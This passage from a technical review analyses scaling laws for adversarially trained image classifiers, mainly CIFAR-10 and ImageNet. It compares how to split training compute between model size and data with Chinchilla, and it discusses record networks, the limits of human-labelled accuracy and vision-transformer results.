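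For PFGM++ images and 10^25 FLOPs, far more compute than any of the training runs used, the three fits predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The first forecast is the least believable because it comes from a power law with no floor and is below the minimum loss for these images in the other two fits, which is 0.56 in the second and about 0.62 in the third.

### How close the rule is to Chinchilla's

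| Fit | a (model size) | b (samples) | Growth in N for tenfold compute | Growth in D for tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves, FID 35.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Training curves, FID 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 3.6× | 2.7× |
| Second fit, FID 1.76 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 3.0× | 3.3× |
| Third fit, FID 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3.0× | 3.4× |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit, text | 0.51 | 0.49 | 3.3× | 3.1× |

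For good images, the robust exponents fall on both sides of Chinchilla's, and the fits differ from each other more than robust training differs from text. These results give no reason to think that robust training needs a different growth rule when good images are plentiful.

The value of 0.56 may be somewhat too high. In the second fit, the optimal number of images exceeds 100 million above about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. No run in the main grid had more than 100 million images, although the largest used nearly ten times that much compute. Above that threshold, only larger networks could lower the best loss, which pushes the fitted a upwards.

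The first method also uses losses from the middle of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that such a loss is higher than the final loss of a run scheduled to end at the same point, because the learning rate has not yet come down. In their version of the method, all the selected points came from the last 15 per cent of a run. Bartoldson and colleagues had only five run lengths, each up to three times the one before, so some of their points may come from earlier in training.

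Robust training differs more clearly from training on text in how much the loss falls with extra compute. In the second fit, α and β are both about a third lower than in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Because both drop by a similar proportion, the split hardly changes, but the loss falls more slowly. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 370 times the compute, compared with about 50 times for text. This comparison is rough because the two losses measure different things.

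Robust accuracy still improves more with compute than Debenedetti and colleagues had estimated. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L for networks trained on their best images. By this formula, increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPs, with the best split at each budget, would raise robust accuracy from about 70 to 73 per cent. The earlier study's exponent of 0.01 would give about half that increase.

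The number of samples per parameter cannot be compared in the same way, because images and tokens are different units of data. The second fit gives about 3 images per parameter at 10^20 FLOPs, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, but this does not mean that robust classifiers need less data. A token is a piece of a word, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the network applies each parameter to it at an average of 146 positions. Counting positions instead of images would raise the ratio from 3 to more than 400. The exponents do not depend on the unit, because multiplying D by a constant changes B but not α or β.

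### No joint fit for clean and robust accuracy

Comparing the exponents mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effects of architecture and data type. Chinchilla was a transformer trained on text without attacks, while Bartoldson's networks were convolutional classifiers trained on attacked images. Bryant and Liu warn that fitted constants depend on the architecture, the training recipe and how parameters are counted. Ordinary training on images could have an exponent well away from one half, since published values for visual models range from 0.37 to 0.57. In that case, adversarial training would change the best split even though its exponent resembles Chinchilla's.

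The fitted TRADES loss mixes clean and attacked performance. If clean accuracy required faster growth in samples and stability required faster growth in model size, the exponent for the mixture could fall between the exponents for each. A line relates the loss to robust accuracy with an R² of 0.98, so the networks with the lowest loss are usually the most robust. However, the line covers only robust accuracy, and because it spans a wide range of losses, it may not correctly rank networks that differ by less than a point.

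The direct test would be to train the same networks on the same images with and without attacks, then fit one law to the ordinary loss and another to the robust loss. A simpler test would be to fit clean and robust accuracy separately on the existing adversarial runs. No published study appears to have done either.

Prach and Lampert (2024) come closest in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, where they measured both accuracies as the amount of data changed. They trained classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of robustness on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep compute constant. Each doubling of the dataset added about 5 points of guaranteed robust accuracy. In a separate experiment, more compute on the same data helped much less. They did not fit a law for dividing compute between N and D.

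Other studies cover only part of the question. Debenedetti and colleagues used their own runs to fit robust accuracy but relied on published results for ordinary training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size across existing models. Those models differed in training data and objectives, and the fitted line has no term for training length.

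### Small networks on large datasets

Bartoldson and colleagues excluded a run from the second and third fits if the network had fewer than 100 million parameters, training used more than 10 million images, and those images had an FID below 10. Small networks underfitted in these conditions. WRN-28-4, for example, ended its longest runs with higher losses than the formula predicted. The researchers could have added a term for this underfitting, but they preferred a law for the large networks and shorter runs that were usual in the field.

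This exclusion matters for the choice between size and longer training because the main fit places its optimum among the kind of runs it left out. On the best images, the exclusion removed 12 of the 40 runs, all of them small networks with long training. None of the remaining 28 had more than about 1.7 images per parameter, yet the fitted law gives about 3 as the best ratio. With the published constants, the best split at every budget from about 3 × 10^17 to 2.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, nearly the whole range of compute in the experiment, is a network of under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million images.

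Bartoldson and colleagues checked the effect by fitting the second formula again with all the runs. The constants became

A = 7.6, B = 9.70, E = 0.49, α = 0.25, β = 0.23, ε = 0.14, ζ = −0.25.

In the refit, the optimal model size for the best images and 10^20 FLOPs falls from 65 million parameters to 62 million, and the exponent a stays at about 0.48. The refit is better evidence for the rule than the main fit because it includes runs with up to 17 images per parameter, well above the recommended 3.

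Some doubt remains because both versions add the two penalties. Videau's team later found that for language models this form misjudges the loss when a network is very small or very large for its data. If a network of moderate size also begins to underfit earlier than the formula predicts, the true optimum is a somewhat larger network trained for less time. The problem is more serious for a developer who plans to make up for a very small network with very long training, perhaps to save compute when using it, because the formula underestimates the network's loss and therefore the extra compute it would need to match a larger one.

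The law predicted an optimal network size of 79 million parameters, instead of 267 million, for the compute budget of Wang's best run. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of that size to find out whether it would be more robust.

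## 2024: A smaller network trained longer against a larger one at equal compute

Bartoldson and colleagues tested their law at the compute budget Wang's team had used to train a WRN-70-16 on 100 million samples. That network classified 70.69 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, the record for standard wide residual networks, although another team had since reached 71.07 per cent with a modified design. Bartoldson's team used the same compute to train WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and showed it about three and a half times as many images. The smaller network reached 71.59 per cent, and it needs about 70 per cent less compute to classify an image.

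Clean accuracy did not rise along with robust accuracy. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists 93.11 per cent for the smaller network and 93.25 for the larger. The gap is only 14 images in a test set of 10,000, so it is weak evidence that choosing longer training over a larger network helps robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. The result does fit the earlier runs by Wang's team, in which training for six times as many epochs raised robust accuracy about three times as much as clean accuracy.

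### Four networks near one budget

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained two networks of intermediate size. Their paper lists the sizes and sample counts separately, so the pairs below are the ones that fit the stated budgets. The last column gives the change from the old record that their second fit predicts if every image has an FID of 1.65.

| Network | Parameters | Samples seen | Training FLOPs | Predicted change |
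|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (old record) | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10^20 | – |
| WRN-82-12 | 178 million | 150 million | 2.1 × 10^20 | +0.2 points |
| WRN-58-12 | 122 million | 175 million | 1.7 × 10^20 | 0.0 points |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 349 million | 2.2 × 10^20 | +0.4 points |

At the full budget, smaller networks reached higher robust accuracy. WRN-58-12 matched the old record with 20 per cent fewer training FLOPs, as the formula predicts. Its predicted losses for the two runs agree to three decimal places.

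### The prediction by hand

The published constants are enough to reproduce the forecast. For images with an FID of 1.65, the quality of the best generator, the two terms that depend on quality are

B′ = 9.89 × 2.65^(−0.28) ≈ 7.53 and E′ = 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 ≈ 0.561.

The old record used 7822 × 267 million × 100 million ≈ 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, so any network on the same budget must have N × D = 2.67 × 10^16. The formula for the best split then gives

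G = [(0.24 × 6.69) / (0.23 × 7.53)]^(1/0.47) ≈ 0.85,

N_opt ≈ 0.85 × (2.67 × 10^16)^0.489 ≈ 93 million parameters,

D_opt ≈ 2.67 × 10^16 / 93 million ≈ 287 million images.

Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at 79 million parameters. Most of the difference probably comes from rounding in the published constants, and it hardly affects the loss.

| Split | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Floor | Total loss |
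|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million parameters, 100 million images | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.733 |
| 93 million parameters, 287 million images | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.561 | 0.728 |

The previous record model was trained on too little data for its size. Moving to the best split of compute between size and data lowers the data penalty by more than it raises the size penalty, but the total loss falls by only 0.005. Bartoldson's line relating loss to accuracy has a slope of about −0.75, so this is a gain of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy.

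### Why a bad split costs so little

The old record was nearly three times the optimal size and lost less than half a point by it. To see why, multiply the best N by a factor ω and divide the best D by the same factor, which keeps compute fixed. The size penalty P changes to P·ω^(−α) and the data penalty changes by a factor of ω^β. At the optimum these two changes cancel for small ω, and what remains is approximately

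extra loss ≈ ½ · αP · (α + β) · (ln ω)² ≈ 0.0046 · (ln ω)².

A network twice or half the optimal size therefore has a loss about 0.002 higher, or robust accuracy 0.17 points lower. The exponents are small, so tripling the network cuts the size penalty by only 23 per cent. The two penalties together make up less than a quarter of the loss, and the rest is a floor that stays the same however compute is split between model size and training length.

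Measured in compute, the same mistake looks larger, because compute lowers the loss so slowly. The relevant quantity is the overhead: how much more compute a network of the wrong size needs in order to reach the loss of the best one. If the network is ω_N times the optimal size, it needs

ω_D = [1 − (β/α)·(ω_N^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β)

times the optimal number of samples, and ω_N × ω_D times the compute. Take a network of half the optimal size. Its size penalty is 18 per cent higher, since 0.5^(−0.24) ≈ 1.18. To make up for this, the data penalty has to fall by about 17 per cent, which takes 2.3 times as many samples. Half the size and 2.3 times the samples come to 1.14 times the compute.

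| Size relative to the optimum | Samples needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 208× | 21× |
| 0.25 | 7.9× | 2.0× |
| 0.5 | 2.3× | 1.14× |
| 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 2 | 0.55× | 1.10× |
| 2.87 (the old record) | 0.43× | 1.23× |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size adds roughly 10 per cent to the training compute. Rounding of the constants does not explain the gap between 10 and 14 per cent, but either increase is small given that the smaller network takes half the compute to use. With the 14 per cent figure and the 93-million-parameter optimum, the smaller network saves enough compute in use to offset the extra training after classifying about 2.2 billion images.

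Below that size, the compute needed to match the optimal network rises quickly. A network a quarter of the optimal size needs twice the compute, and one a tenth of the size needs 21 times as much. Below about a twentieth, or 5 million parameters at this budget, the size penalty alone exceeds the sum of the two penalties at the optimum, so no amount of data is enough. Very small networks probably need even more compute than the formula predicts, because the smallest ones in the experiment did worse than predicted on long runs.

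### What else changed

WRN-82-8 gained 0.9 points, more than twice the predicted 0.4. Each network was trained only once, but randomness in training is unlikely to explain the other 0.5 points, since repeated runs by Wang's team varied much less than that. Several other differences between the two runs could have contributed.

The images were better and more varied. Wang's team used 50 million images from EDM, whose FID is 1.82. WRN-82-8 trained on 300 million distinct images, a third from each of the three best generators. By the formula, lowering the FID from 1.82 to 1.65 would add about 0.3 points at this budget, but only one of the three generators reached 1.65. Their average of 1.74 would add closer to 0.1 points. The additional images probably helped little, since Wang's team had seen almost no gain between 20 million and 50 million.

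Bartoldson and colleagues also changed the training settings. They mixed in one real CIFAR-10 picture for every seven generated ones, where Wang's team had usually mixed in one for every four. WRN-82-8 processed 349 million samples in all, so it still trained on each real picture nearly 900 times. Bartoldson's team doubled the batch size to 2,048 and chose learning rates in a preliminary search by comparing accuracy on attacked test images, which can inflate the result slightly.

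The networks also differ in shape, which favours the new one. The ratio of total blocks to the sum of the widening factors is 0.7 for WRN-70-16 and 1.6 for WRN-82-8, so the smaller network is much closer to the 2.3 that Huang's team found best. In Huang's experiments, reshaping alone added about 2 points, more than the whole gain here. WRN-58-12 is a better test of the rule in this respect because its ratio, 0.75, is almost the same as the old record holder's. It still matched the record with a fifth less compute.

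None of these totals includes the compute for generating the images, and including it favours the larger network. At the generation speed that Wang's team reported for EDM, the 300 million images for WRN-82-8 take about 2,600 GPU-hours, and the 50 million for WRN-70-16 take about 440. Training WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs takes about 2,650 GPU-hours. If WRN-82-8 takes about as long to train, it needs some 70 per cent more GPU time in all when a developer generates the images for that one run. Bartoldson and colleagues had already made most of their images for the scaling experiments, so they could reuse them. For a developer who starts without any, WRN-58-12, with its 150 million distinct images, would be a more sensible choice than WRN-82-8.

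A new run of WRN-70-16 with 100 million samples from the same mixture of images and with the same tuning would settle the matter. The scaling experiments included that network at that length, but without real images, and they included no network close to 79 million parameters. There is good evidence that WRN-70-16 was too large for its budget, since all three fits agree on this and two smaller networks did better at the same budget, but there is poor evidence that the split of compute alone is worth 0.9 points.

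### Seven times the compute

Increasing the compute budget raised robust accuracy more than splitting it better had. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-94-16, which has 366 million parameters, on 500 million samples. This took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, nearly seven times the old budget. The model reached 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, 3.0 points above the old record and 2.1 above WRN-82-8.

They trained another network entirely on generated images, each seen once, and it reached 71.7 per cent. By elimination, this was WRN-82-16, with 316 million parameters and 300 million samples. The next table compares the measured accuracies with forecasts from the second fit. The forecasts all use an FID of 1.65 and include a one-point deduction because AutoAttack is stronger than the PGD attack on which the accuracy line is based.

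| Network | Training FLOPs | Real pictures in the mix | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 2.1 × 10^20 | Yes | 69.8% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 2.2 × 10^20 | Yes | 70.2% | 71.59% |
| WRN-82-16 | 7.4 × 10^20 | No | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| WRN-94-16 | 1.4 × 10^21 | Yes | 72.6% | 73.71% |

Rounding in the constants could shift all four forecasts together by about a point, so the differences between rows are more informative than the individual values. Although the formula was fitted mostly to smaller runs, it predicts a gain of 2.4 points from WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16, fairly close to the measured gain of 2.1.

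The three networks that trained partly on real pictures did 0.9 to 1.4 points better than forecast, while the one without them came within 0.1 points of its forecast. Real pictures may therefore be worth about a point at these budgets. But when Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of real pictures for a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), training without any did only 0.2 points worse than the best mixture.

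WRN-94-16 is not at the optimum either. The optimum for its budget, calculated from the rounded constants, is about 240 million parameters and 770 million samples. WRN-94-16 is predicted to score 0.05 points below that optimum, a difference far too small to measure.

### A ceiling near 90 per cent

Even with unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the loss in the second fit is still 0.48. On Bartoldson's line relating loss to accuracy, that corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8 per cent, which no division of compute can exceed.

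The figure is uncertain. The third fit has a loss floor of 0.52, which puts the accuracy ceiling at 87 per cent. With images as good as those from the best generator in the study, the two fits give about 84 and 79 per cent. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, since the best network in the study had a loss of roughly 0.7. The relationship cannot stay linear down to a loss of zero, where it would give an accuracy of 126 per cent.

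Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs even with perfect images, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record run. The exact number means little because it depends heavily on how the formula's constants are rounded. With the rounded constants, 10^30 FLOPs brings accuracy to 88.7 per cent, about a point below the ceiling, and halving the remaining gap would take another 370 times the compute. Their estimate of human accuracy, 90.5 per cent, is slightly above the ceiling, so the rounded formula never reaches it. Any reasonable choice of constants still leads to the practical conclusion that larger budgets cannot bring a classifier close to human performance with this method.

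### People and the same images

The human figure comes from a small study of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated WRN-94-16. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. They worked at their own pace over several days, in batches of 100. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

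On average, the three people labelled about 64 per cent of the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label all of the other 7,371 test images correctly, since the network had, which gave a human accuracy of 90.46 per cent over the full test set. The same calculation gives 85.31 per cent for GPT-4.

Some attacks changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of those, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, for instance because a horse had come to look like a dog. The others showed nothing recognisable. Without the invalid images, the record network scores 79.49 per cent and the human estimate rises to 96.46 per cent.

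This is evidence that the benchmark has a limit below 100 per cent, and that an attack allowed to change every colour value by 8 steps can sometimes change what a tiny picture shows. It is much weaker evidence for a limit of 90 in particular. Three colleagues who know the dataset are a very small sample, and the assumption about the other 7,371 images makes the human figure an upper estimate. They also made mistakes on clean images. Their accuracy on the attacked images was 25 per cent lower than on the clean ones, which implies that they got 85 to 89 per cent of the clean versions right. Three or four points of the human error would then come from CIFAR-10's blurry pictures and not from AutoAttack. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is probably partly a coincidence.

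People could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, or 72 per cent, so invalid images do not account for most of its failures. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give another reason to think that the gap to human vision is real. They started from random noise and altered it until a network was at least 90 per cent confident that it showed a given class. Then they estimated how many independent directions such images can vary in. For an ordinary WRN-28-10, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, one for each colour value, while real pictures of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 directions. If a network classifies so many meaningless images as cats, almost any picture of a dog will be close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the number of directions fell as robust accuracy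 rose, but even for the most robust networks it remained far above the number for real pictures.

### The record since 2024

WRN-94-16 still led the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench in April 2026, with WRN-82-8 third and the older WRN-70-16 fifth. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists WRN-94-16 first. MeanSparse, in second place, adds an operation to the trained WRN-94-16 without retraining it. It scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.10 per cent under an attack adapted to the added operation, which is lower than WRN-94-16's score without that operation.

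Wu and colleagues achieved the highest accuracy reported outside the leaderboard, 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack, by changing the architecture. They trained ViT-L/2, a vision transformer with 302 million parameters, on 500 million samples, using only the 50 million EDM images from Wang's team. Judging by its size, the transformer took about 1.5 times the training compute of WRN-94-16. Under Bartoldson's law, a wide residual network would need about three times the compute of WRN-94-16 to gain as much accuracy, even with the better images.

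The forecast of slow progress has held so far for wide residual networks, but mainly because the leaderboard lists no larger training run to test it. The law predicts a gain of about two points from a budget of 10^22 FLOPs, seven times the budget of the record run.

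## 2024 to 2026: ImageNet, vision transformers and certified networks

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their law to one family of convolutional networks, one attack limit and images of 32 × 32 pixels. Under those conditions, N and D should grow at roughly the same rate if the images are good. Whether this holds for photographs, transformers or networks with a mathematical guarantee is harder to tell, because most of the larger studies were designed to set records and increased compute along with everything else. The best available evidence comes from a few pairs of runs in those studies that used nearly the same compute.

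### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so attacking every training image at full size takes a lot of compute. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a two-stage method that avoids most of that compute. Its networks were vision transformers, which split a picture into square patches and process each patch as a token. ViT-L/16, for example, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives 196 tokens and a 112-pixel image gives 49.

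The long first stage uses 112-pixel images and a single attack step, and the short second stage uses 224-pixel images and three steps. The attack limit is 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. An image in the second stage takes about seven times as much compute as one in the first, by the count of forward passes used earlier.

They tested these choices on ViT-B/16, the smallest of their networks. Using small images in the first stage cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3 per cent. The second stage takes about 60 per cent as much compute as the first, and using that compute to lengthen the first stage instead gave much worse results.

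That last test, which holds compute fixed, shows that a developer also has to decide when in a run to use strong attacks. It complicates the formula C = kND, because k is about seven times larger for the last images than for the first.

### Size, images and length, one at a time

The earlier ImageNet tests, up to ResNet-638, varied only depth. Wang and colleagues varied network size, the training set and the number of samples seen in the first stage. ImageNet-1K, the usual training set, has 1.28 million images, and ImageNet-21K has about 13 million.

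| Network | Training images | First-stage samples | Published compute (10^19) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
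| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |

In the published compute figures, each attack step and each parameter update appears to count as one forward pass, and each multiply-add as one operation. Counting this way reproduces the figure of 1.7 for ViT-L/16. A full FLOP count would be nearly five times as high, but the ratios between runs would change little.

On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-B to ViT-L multiplied compute by 3.4 and raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H multiplied compute by 3.4 again but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, although clean accuracy rose by 1.7. With so few distinct images, the best network for clean accuracy can therefore be larger than the one worth training for robustness.

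ViT-L gained 1.4 points from training on ImageNet-21K with the same number of samples and no extra compute, and a further 2.2 points from three times as many samples. On this larger dataset, the extra parameters of ViT-H helped again, and it led ViT-L by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger networks need larger datasets, citing the Chinchilla rule. The comparison between ViT-H and ViT-L is not fully controlled, because ViT-H trained with two attack steps instead of one in the first stage, and on 84-pixel images in the last run.

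### Pairs with nearly equal compute

None of these tests held total compute fixed, but the results for ViT-L on ImageNet-21K allow an estimate. To use as much compute as ViT-H, ViT-L would need about 2.35 billion first-stage samples, three times as many as in its longest run on that dataset. If tripling the samples again added about as much accuracy as it did the first time, ViT-L would reach about 60.4 per cent robust accuracy and 78.6 per cent clean accuracy, against 60.5 and 79.0 for ViT-H. A larger model and longer training therefore look about equally good on both measures. The estimate probably slightly overstates the accuracy of the longer run, because that run would use each image about 180 times.

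An actual run comes close to this hypothetical one. ViT-L was trained on 2.56 billion samples from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It learned to match each picture to its caption, which a frozen text network had turned into numbers. It used 9 per cent more compute than the larger ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21K and was 1.7 points more robust, with clean accuracy 1.5 points higher. The estimate above suggests that nearly all of this lead came from the new images.

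A second pair has the opposite result. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, with a modified first layer. Wang and colleagues list two of them, both trained on ImageNet-1K with three attack steps:

| Network | Parameters | Samples seen | Published compute (10^19) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
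|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 320 million | 2.0 | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 128 million | 1.8 | 77.0% | 57.7% |

The larger network used 10 per cent less compute and was 1.4 points more robust. One likely reason is repetition, since the smaller network went through the same 1.28 million images 250 times and the larger one only 100 times. Both also started from weights produced by ordinary training, and the larger network's starting weights may have been better. The totals leave out the compute for that earlier training. Starting from pretrained weights is common on ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for instance, describes ImageNet runs that begin from strong pretrained checkpoints and add 4 million generated images. A full accounting would include the earlier training, which also increases D.

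The largest AdvXL runs used DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.3 billion web images. Both networks were trained on 5.12 billion samples in the first stage and then fine-tuned in the same way. These accuracies were measured under AutoAttack.

| Network | Published compute (10^19) | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, radius 2 | l1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
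| ViT-g/14 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The last two columns show robustness to attacks that the networks were not trained against. The l2 attacks are limited in the overall length of the alteration, and the l1 attacks are limited in the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels.

ViT-g/14 beat the previous record by 11.4 points. Comparing it with ViT-H/14 doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because ViT-g used 1.6 times as much compute for the same number of samples. The paper lists ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, but that is the size of ViT-L. The usual figure for ViT-H is 632 million, which fits the compute ratio, since ViT-g has 1,013 million.

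With the compute used for ViT-g, ViT-H could have trained on about 8.2 billion samples. If it had improved at the rate ViT-L did on ImageNet-21K, the extra samples would have added about 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 from the larger network. The difference is about 15 of the 5,000 test images, and the 0.9 estimate relies on a rate from a smaller network and different data. It is therefore unclear whether the larger network or longer training was the better choice.

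### Generated images on ImageNet

Image generators, like web collections, can help with the shortage of images. Earlier work with generated images on ImageNet had brought only small gains. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, used more generated images and larger networks, and reached 71.54 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, half a percentage point above ViT-g/14.

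Wu and colleagues also found that the training loss began to oscillate and that the networks then overfitted to the attacks, a problem the CIFAR-10 law does not cover. They changed their training strategy to reduce the oscillation. A formula that predicts loss from N and D assumes that training runs smoothly to its end, so an unstable recipe could make long runs look like a poor use of compute when the real problem is the recipe. They credit both generated data and model size for their result, but a gain from the two together does not show which gives more for the same FLOPs.

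### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

Architecture can matter as much as how compute is split between model size and training length. In the AdvXL experiments, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points on ImageNet-1K, but with LAION-400M added, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points. Transformers seem to need more images to overtake convolutional networks.

The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2, which has 85 million parameters and uses patches of 2 × 2 pixels, for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and generated pictures. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9 per cent when trained on real pictures alone and 73.8 per cent when trained on nine generated pictures for every real one.

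The constant in C = kND also changes. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 256 patches, plus one extra token for the classification, and each parameter does one multiplication and one addition per token. With 27 forward passes per training image, that makes

k ≈ 2 × 257 × 27 ≈ 13,900,

compared with 7,822 for wide residual networks. This alone leaves the exponents unchanged, but a transformer could also have its own α and β.

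Wu and colleagues tried a larger transformer and a longer run, under the usual l-infinity limit and an l2 limit of 0.5. The FLOP totals below use the constant above.

| Attack | Network | Epochs | Training FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| l-infinity | ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
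| l-infinity | ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| l2 | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 96.53% | 85.40% |
| l2 | ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 96.73% | 85.86% |
| l2 | ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 96.82% | 85.67% |

This comparison is the closest to a controlled test outside the wide residual networks. Both networks used the same images, optimiser and batch size, but the smaller one trained on three times as many samples. It used about 16 per cent fewer FLOPs than the larger one, or 8 per cent less time at the training speeds the team measured. It was 0.35 points more robust under the l-infinity attack and 0.19 points more robust under the l2 attack.

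Those are leads of 35 and 19 pictures out of 10,000, from single runs, so they are weak evidence that the smaller network is better but good evidence that it is no worse. Bartoldson's law, fitted to quite different networks, would predict a lead of about 0.1 points for these sizes and sample counts, so the shallow valley it describes seems to exist for transformers too. Two sizes are too few to locate its lowest point, and a network smaller than ViT-B might do better still.

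The table also gives some evidence on whether robust and clean accuracy need different splits between model size and training length. Under the l-infinity attack, training ViT-B for longer raised robust accuracy by 1.21 points and clean accuracy by 0.57, while enlarging it raised them by 0.86 and 0.40. Robust accuracy gained slightly more than twice as much as clean accuracy in both cases, as one would expect if the best split were the same for both. Under the l2 attack, longer training did more for robust accuracy and the larger network did more for clean accuracy. This weakly suggests different splits, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

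ViT-B also compares well with the convolutional networks. After 2,000 epochs it was 0.6 points more robust than WRN-70-16, with 56 per cent of the training compute. But WRN-70-16 was too large for its budget, and the better-balanced WRN-82-8 was slightly ahead of ViT-B, though it was trained with more compute and better images. Part of ViT-B's advantage could also come from its optimiser, Lion, since it reached only 75 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary gradient descent. However, Lion improved WRN-28-10 by just 0.1 points.

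Every CIFAR-10 result that relies on generated images may also overstate robustness. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether large generated training sets inflate robustness scores because they closely resemble the benchmark's test images. If they do, part of the measured benefit of longer training on generated images is specific to the benchmark, and the best network for new images would be somewhat larger than the law recommends.

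### Existing models without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 image models that others had already trained, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks shift colours, overlay geometric masks, paste in objects, corrupt the image or replace the photograph with a drawing or other rendition. None uses gradients to find the worst alteration, and the main comparison is between models without adversarial training. The study therefore covers a broader and milder kind of robustness than AutoAttack measures.

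Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. Taken alone, ten times as much data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually had larger datasets, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. A fit with both variables gives

success rate = 137.67 − 12.53 × log10(parameters) − 0.46 × log10(images),

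so that almost all of the apparent benefit of data belongs to size.

This formula would be absurd as advice on compute. It predicts that, at a fixed product of parameters and images, a network ten times as large trained on a tenth of the images always does 12 points better, so the best network would be enormous and would train on almost nothing. The Chinchilla formula has an optimum because each of its terms flattens out, but this formula is linear in the logarithms and has none. Total compute also cannot be calculated from dataset size, which counts distinct images and not how often a model trained on each.

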